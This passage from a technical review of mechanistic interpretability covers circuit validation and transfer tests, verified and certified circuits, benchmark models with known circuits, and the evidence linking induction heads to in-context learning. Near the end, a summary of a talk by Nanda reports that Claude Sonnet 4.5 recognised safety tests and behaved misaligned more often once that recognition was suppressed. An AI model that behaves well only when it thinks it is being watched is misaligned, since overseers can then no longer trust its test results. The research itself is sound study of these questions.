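An experiment on clock times in Qwen2.5-7B shows why the controls matter. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on the other tasks. Restoring the leading head at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Copying that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. Copying from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338 nats, so the first increase is not evidence that the head transferred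 addition.

| Model and task | Heads | Damage repaired | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | One | 82% | No larger than the control |
| Llama, digits | One | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | One | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | Another | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | One | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Five | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparisons | One | 95% | Similar to the controls |
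| Mistral, comparisons | Five | 83% | Similar to the controls |

All eight passed the first three tests and failed the fourth. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts for each kind of task.

Quirke also checked whether this kind of intervention can detect a transferable state at all. In Qwen, adding a known task vector to a prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same vector could not override an explicit instruction. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best control. This worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two had not formed a compact state to move.

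Both checks worked on the residual stream, but no attention head in a real model gave a positive example. The failures could therefore mean that the heads hold no portable instruction, that several components hold it together, or that the test is not sensitive enough. A head can also be useful without holding anything that makes sense in another prompt. The results count against concluding from the first three tests that a head carries an operation, but they don't rule out that it helps choose one.

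### What the 2026 guarantees prove

Two methods from 2026 replace some of this sampling with mathematical guarantees, each for a different part of the problem.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* verifies that a circuit agrees with its network over a continuous range of inputs. It places a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feeds both the same input, and uses a program called a verifier to prove that no input in the range makes their outputs differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$:

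$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of a test input}$$

The paper compares this with an ordinary search that checks agreement only on sampled inputs. "Robust" in the table means the agreement held throughout the surrounding range.

| Image dataset | Parts, ordinary search | Robust, ordinary search | Parts, verified search | Time, verified search |
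|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits were robust in every case and only slightly larger, but ordinary searches were faster, each taking less than a second. A similar check proves that the circuit still agrees with the network when the parts outside it are replaced with any values that a range of inputs could produce. This partly answers the complaint that scores depend on an arbitrary choice of replacement values.

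The proof covers only inputs close to the chosen ones, and it depends on the tolerance. It shows that the outputs agree, but doesn't establish that the circuit is unique or correctly interpreted. The experiments used small image networks because current verifiers can't handle large language models.

Another weakness is that adding or removing a few prompts can change the circuit that a search finds. To address this, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run the search many times, deleting each prompt with probability $p$ before each run. They include a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and rule it out if it is absent from more than that share. They also leave out components that meet neither condition.

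The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone edits $r$ prompts. With probability $p^r$, a run deletes all of them, and the edits make no difference to it. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the runs by at most $1-p^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ still appears in more than half of the runs if

$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}$$

For images, Anani and colleagues mostly use $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. Deleting 90% of the examples each time would cover five changes, and deleting 99% would cover 59, but the search would then need a very large set of examples. The shares are estimates from 1,000 runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. Reusing calculations between runs keeps the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

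In GPT-2 small, the method's certified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) had 58% fewer connections than the circuit found by the underlying search, EAP-IG, and both circuits gave the right name every time. Leaving out unstable connections is therefore useful even without the guarantee.

Stability does not imply correctness, because a search that always returned the same wrong heads would be perfectly stable. The accuracy results for images also need careful interpretation. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network. Circuits that do so much better than the full network do not faithfully describe how it handles those photographs. Anani and colleagues test the circuit for each kind of object only on pictures of that object, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile"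 would score 100% on the crocodile pictures.

### Practising on models with known circuits

Researchers can test these checks on models whose circuits they already know. Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit follows from the program. Both artificial models in Shi and colleagues' study came from Tracr, and their circuits passed all three strict tests, which shows that a correct circuit can pass.

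However, Tracr models are very different from trained ones, because most of their weights and internal values are zero and none of their features overlap. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 86 more realistic transformers trained to follow known circuits. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

Training a model only to give the right answers would not control how it gets them. An earlier method also swapped values between inputs, both in the program and in the matching parts of the transformer, and penalised any difference between the resulting outputs. This still allowed parts with no assigned role to contribute to the computation. Gupta and colleagues also swapped the values of those parts and penalised any change in the answer. They trained the main 16 models until both checks passed every time on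 separate validation data. The resulting weights looked much more like those of ordinary trained models than Tracr's did.

On these 16 models, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier comparisons had left it uncertain which of the two was better. EAP-IG was a strong competitor to ACDC. Plain EAP did poorly, although it does well on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

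A search method that can't find the circuit in one of these models needs fixing before anyone uses it on a language model. Success is less informative because each model performs only one task and so has too few features to show superposition. The training also prevents parts outside the circuit from affecting how the answer varies, which rules out unlisted backup heads like the ones that complicated the search in GPT-2 small.

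## From one mechanism to a general principle

A circuit that passes every test in GPT-2 small is established only for that model. Researchers usually hope to show that the same mechanism forms in other models or that a model uses one mechanism for many tasks, or to find a law that predicts, from a model's architecture and training data, which mechanisms will form. Evidence for one of these generalizations provides little support for the others. For instance, every transformer might contain induction heads but use them almost only for copying.

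In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the best-known general claim, that similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. They called this universality. In four image models of different design, they found neurons that respond to curves, and others that respond to a boundary between a smooth area and a finely detailed one. They described this evidence as anecdotal. They also warned that two neurons can be active on the same pictures without being the same feature. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would both respond to pictures of dogs.

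If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for those features in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for cases in between, where some lessons carry over to other models and others don't.

### The same mechanism in other models

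Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily, so the fourth head in layer 3 of one model has no special relation to the fourth head in layer 3 of another, even if both models have the same design and training data. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) therefore asks what it means for two models to have the same circuit, and suggests five axes along which they might correspond.

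| Axis | What has to match | Example for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job | Both continue repeated random tokens |
| Position | The layer, or the relative depth | Both are in the middle layers |
| Development | The point in training | Both form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relations | The links to other components | Both read from a previous-token head |
| Configuration | The geometry of weights or activity | Both occupy a similar region of weight space |

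Trott treats function as the minimum, and the other axes as ways to describe how far the similarity goes. Heads can match in function but differ in relations. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second kind of induction in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second "James" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to "Bond", without needing a previous-token head. This works only in models that, like GPT-2, add information about position to the residual stream. Both kinds of induction head attend to the same place, so the usual induction score doesn't distinguish them.

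Trott examined the development and position of previous-token heads in nine training runs of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size used different random seeds. Trott ran the 36 models on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and measured how much each head attended to the previous token.

In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared around step 1,000, after about 2 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. In larger models, the score started to rise slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The heads' location varied much more. Even in the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and their location agreed little between sizes.

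The 95% figure makes the timing result look more precise than it is, because Pythia's only checkpoints around the onset are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000. All the models also used the same batch size, which strongly affects when induction heads form, so previous-token heads might appear at a different point in models trained with other settings. Trott measured only attention and did not test whether the heads had the same effect on predictions. The case was chosen partly because it was easy. If findings did not carry over between random seeds of one small model, they would be unlikely to carry over in harder cases.

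Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, made a similar comparison for whole circuits. At every checkpoint of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They did this for each of four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than, verb agreement and gendered pronouns. The relevant types of attention head emerged after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes, with induction heads appearing after about 2 billion tokens and name movers after 2 to 8 billion.

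But the individual heads kept changing. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head faded towards the end of training as a head in the last layer took over its role. The model's performance remained stable throughout.

To see whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers worked out the IOI circuit of the fully trained model, then measured how much of the effect at each step of the circuit came from the expected types of head at earlier checkpoints. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer, with no sudden shifts. The same types of head were also important in larger models, although Pythia-160M did not use the duplicate-token heads that the others did. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the correct name's score in GPT-2 small,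 helped in Pythia by lowering the wrong name's score.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out. A description of the heads' roles may remain correct even if a list of the heads from one checkpoint is soon out of date. But with a share of 50%, a lot of other processing could also be involved. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied one family of models on simple tasks, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

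### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers, if one includes heads that match and copy loosely. Their evidence came from 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training, but that could have another cause, so the researchers changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at position $j$ with the one before it:

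$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, which $\sigma$ turns into a number between 0 and 1. In the James Bond example, the key at "Bond" can now contain "James" without help from another head, so one layer is enough for induction. If induction heads produce in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it, and they did. In two-layer models, it appeared earlier than without the change. The experiment shows that induction is sufficient for a large improvement, but a large model may also achieve it in other ways.

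The ablations are stronger evidence. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, while removing most other heads increased it. This can happen because the measure of in-context learning was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and a model that has lost some of its general knowledge has more to gain from the context.

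"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations of heads in its large models, but it describes induction heads there that could do more than copy. One head in a model with 13 billion parameters helped with translation by attending to the matching word in another language. Another was tested on lines such as "January bird" and "grey bird", each followed by a number for its type. On "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across a range of such problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions.

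The researchers graded their own evidence as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The alternative that worried them most was that larger models, which have more heads, might form other combinations of heads at the same time as induction heads, and that these might contribute more than the induction heads do. They added that the mechanism could change later in training without affecting their measure, which hardly changes after the induction heads form.

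### Function-vector heads

"In-context learning" often refers to few-shot learning, which is more specific than better prediction late in a text. In few-shot learning, the prompt gives several solved examples followed by an unsolved one, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model has to continue with "Cairo". It can't copy this answer because the prompt doesn't contain it.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task. Adding that vector to the model's internal values can make it perform the task without any examples. The search for these heads has three steps:

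1. Record a head's average output on prompts for one task.
2. Take another prompt for the task and shuffle the answers in its examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Insert the average output and measure how much the right answer gains.

Some of the heads with the largest effects were also induction heads. Others attended to the answers in the examples in the same way but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

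Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models the two groups did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads.

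This relation could make the results of an ablation study misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the test but kept any head that was also in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The difference between the two groups grew with model size, and in the smallest model removing either group had about the same effect.

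The 2022 measure mostly gave the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. In the two studies, "in-context learning" refers to different quantities, so they contradict each other much less than their conclusions suggest.

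The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because it tests few-shot performance. Their score measures their effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt evaluated the heads on tasks they had not used to select them, but these were still tasks of the same general kind.

Other ablations confirm that induction heads matter when the answer is a repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but still did better than chance.

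Removing one head has smaller effects. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying in three small models. The effect was weak or undetectable in the GPT-2 family, possibly because other heads compensated. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did at least as much damage as removing the head.

The definition of an induction head also affects the answer. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* found that heads that copy whole words are responsible for translating single words, and suggests that they may matter more widely for in-context learning than heads that copy tokens. When the researchers removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. These results weaken the 2022 claim if "induction head" means a head that copies tokens, but support the looser version intended in 2022.

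### Training without the incentive to copy

Induction heads might still be necessary earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads and found that many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which later declined. No head changed in the other direction. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared.

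Yin and Steinhardt suggested two explanations. Induction may be an early step that helps a model learn the more complex mechanism. Or these heads may have several functions, and their induction scores decline as the other functions take up more of their attention. The second explanation fits less well with the large effect of removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores. They proposed testing the first by interfering with induction during training.

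Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, used a method called HAPAX to train models with a billion parameters from scratch. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the text, the prediction of the second token did not count towards the loss. These tokens stayed in the model's input. The rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss, which suggests how repetitive ordinary text is.

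The HAPAX model learned much less copying. After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued repeated random tokens with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so the loss of training signal alone does not explain the result. The HAPAX model also had fewer and weaker induction heads.

The researchers next tested 34 few-shot tasks whose answers the models could not copy by induction. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear in the examples by chance. The last two columns therefore show accuracy when none of the examples has the same answer as the question.

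| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Linguistic | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Sentence-level | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

On the sentence-level tasks, the ordinary model looked four times as good as HAPAX until the researchers excluded the right answer from the examples in the prompt. It had probably been copying. Across all tasks, the two models performed about equally well on the standard prompts, and HAPAX did better when copying could not help. Function-vector heads still formed and still mattered for these tasks.

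On the measure from 2022, by contrast, the ordinary model's score jumped suddenly, while the HAPAX model's seemed to get worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues left out tokens that induction could predict, the jump disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable, because the original measure had mostly been tracking copying.

A strong burst of induction is therefore not necessary for this kind of few-shot learning. The experiment does not rule out a smaller contribution, because the HAPAX model could still copy somewhat. A stricter version that also excluded near-repetitions was less able to copy and usually did worse than the ordinary model on the standard prompts. When the answer was excluded, however, it did better on 16 of the 26 tasks that showed a clear difference. The main comparison used only one training run for each kind of model, and accuracy was low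 for both. Still, changing what a model learns gives better evidence about development than observing which abilities appear together.

### One mechanism, many tasks

Induction heads contribute to more than one task, including IOI and greater-than, and successor heads also help with greater-than. Merullo and colleagues compared two circuits directly and found that a larger GPT-2 model mostly reuses its IOI heads when it answers questions about the colours of objects.

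If this kind of reuse is common, explaining one circuit makes the next one easier to explain. But a shared head is weak evidence by itself, because some heads support almost any prediction. A head can also be necessary for two tasks without carrying information that makes sense in both, as the failed transfer tests on chat models showed. Researchers need to show that the head receives the same kind of input and has the same kind of effect in each task.

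A model can also repeat a design with different heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, as in "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". Given 16 examples, the model gave the expected answer, here 7, 86% of the time. Path patching identified six heads that seem to carry the instruction "add one" to the final equals sign. Each head contributes part of the instruction. For example, one raises the score of the number just above the true sum, and another lowers the score of the number just below it.

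The arrangement resembles an induction circuit, but its heads pass on an operation instead of a token. The researchers found similar heads in several models. In the model studied, these heads are separate from the function-vector heads, so even within few-shot learning there seems to be more than one way to carry a task.

Olah and colleagues borrowed the term "circuit motif" from biology for a pattern that recurs across circuits made of different parts, and predicted that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits. But motifs are harder to search for, because a detector for attention heads that move tokens may miss heads that move operations.

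### Predicting which mechanisms form

Unlike a catalogue of mechanisms, a law could let researchers predict what a new model will contain before they examine it. Induction heads are the best case so far. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) explains why they are useful. Training data come from many sources with different statistics. In a book about Harry Potter, "Mr." often precedes "Dursley", while in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* it often precedes "Wonka". Over the whole training set, both continuations are plausible. Once "Mr. Dursley" has appeared in a text, an induction head can help the model predict "Dursley" the next time it sees "Mr." If all the text came from one source, the model could learn the right probabilities in advance and would gain much less from induction heads.

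Aoyama and colleagues measured how much repetition is necessary. They generated artificial text with realistic word pairs and controlled two properties. Frequency, $F$, is the share of positions at which the current token has already occurred with something else after it. Reliability, $R$, is how often the same token follows again. They trained 60 small two-layer models on different combinations, and found that the boundary between models that form induction heads and models that don't is roughly

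$$R = 0.156\,F^{-0.378}$$

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be about 37% when frequency is 10%, and about 89% when frequency is 1%. Reliability matters more than the number of repetitions. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not with a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, although repeated pairs made up 9% of the text in both cases.

Repetition alone did not produce clear induction heads in fully artificial text where each token was independent of the one before, even when frequency and reliability were both 90%. Near the boundary, with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, heads formed only if a few words were very common and words also fell into categories.

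Architecture also affects how many induction heads a model forms. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in part that copies earlier text. On sequences of 128 tokens, they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they were better at copying. Such results support the principle that a model forms induction heads when copying lowers its loss and nothing else already does the copying. HAPAX removed most of the benefit of copying, while the copying models supplied another way to do it, and both interventions reduced the number of heads, as expected under this principle.

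This success may be hard to repeat, because few mechanisms have such a simple purpose. A more general theory is the quantization model of neural scaling, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. It treats a model's abilities as separate skills that the model learns in order of how often they are useful. Suppose that the $k$th skill is needed in proportion to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and that a missing skill costs the same amount of loss whenever it is needed. After a model has learned the first $n$ skills, the remaining loss is proportional to

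$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha = 1$, the sum is about 0.095 after 10 skills and 0.01 after 100. The loss therefore falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill in a jump.

Tigges and colleagues see some support for the theory in the Pythia models. These models all trained on the same data, so each skill was useful equally often for every model, and models of different sizes learned the same tasks at similar times. But on the IOI task, the two largest models learned more slowly than several smaller ones, which frequency alone can't explain. The theory also predicts the order in which models learn skills, but not the mechanisms behind them, so it would be equally consistent with either of the two kinds of induction circuit.

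### How much should researchers try to understand?

The results so far most resemble one of the in-between cases that Olah and colleagues described. Several types of attention head recur in many models, but their locations vary, and a mechanism's importance can change with model size. A periodic table of mechanisms would therefore need to record the conditions under which each one forms and matters.

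It is still worth trying to generalize, because someone who knows what a successor head is can find one in a new model in minutes, while the first discovery took a research project. Automated search could analyse each new model from scratch, without a catalogue of known mechanisms, but Trott argues that this would produce a huge number of separate descriptions, and researchers would need a theory of what makes circuits similar to make sense of them.

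Others hope to understand one model completely. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections and makes the models' circuits easier to read. Sparse training is so expensive that the most advanced models will probably never use it. The aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. Understanding one such model might teach people principles that also apply to models they can't read directly.

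Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. Later that year, the team explained its decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Learned dictionaries still leave large errors, backup components obscure the results of interventions, and models that use tools over many steps are much more complicated than models that complete a sentence. The team recommends choosing a concrete problem, trying the simplest method first, and measuring whether it works.

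*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Nanda (2025), used an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better. The researchers could reduce the effect of test recognition without knowing how the model recognised a test.

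The DeepMind team presents complete reverse engineering as one bet among several and does not say that everyone should stop pursuing it. The team also allows for exploration, but suggests limiting it to about two weeks before looking for a task that can validate the findings. Predicting the result of a new intervention counts as such a task, so most of the checks on induction heads would qualify.

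The main objection is that choosing research for its practical payoff could exclude important work. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin would have done badly if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small practical improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers compare every interpretability method with simpler methods on practical tasks, they will keep the methods that score best, whether or not those methods explain anything.

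The history of induction heads supports both sides. Researchers found them because they were curious about two-layer models, and no practical benchmark would have led to the discovery. But the broader claim about in-context learning went uncorrected for several years, partly because few people had tested it on ordinary few-shot tasks, which would have shown the problem sooner.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) raise a more basic doubt, that a complex system may not reduce to small mechanisms at all. Some of the evidence fits this view. The search for a refusal circuit needed over 20,000 connections, and even the well-studied IOI circuit relies on MLP layers that its discoverers left unexplained. If a model's behaviour usually depends on thousands of small contributions, the small circuits in published papers may be exceptions, found because researchers were looking for them. The best reply is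 that simple descriptions can hold at a higher level. In Pythia-160M, the heads changed but the roles stayed much the same. But so far researchers have shown this only for simple tasks.

The field may also be arguing before it has settled its definitions. Olah and colleagues quoted the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow as saying, "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them, which doesn't depend on any particular task. Tigges and colleagues defined it as the smallest part of a model that reproduces its behaviour on a chosen task. By their definition, a model's circuit changes whenever one head takes over from another. If a circuit is instead defined as roles and the connections between them, the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M stayed the same for most of training.
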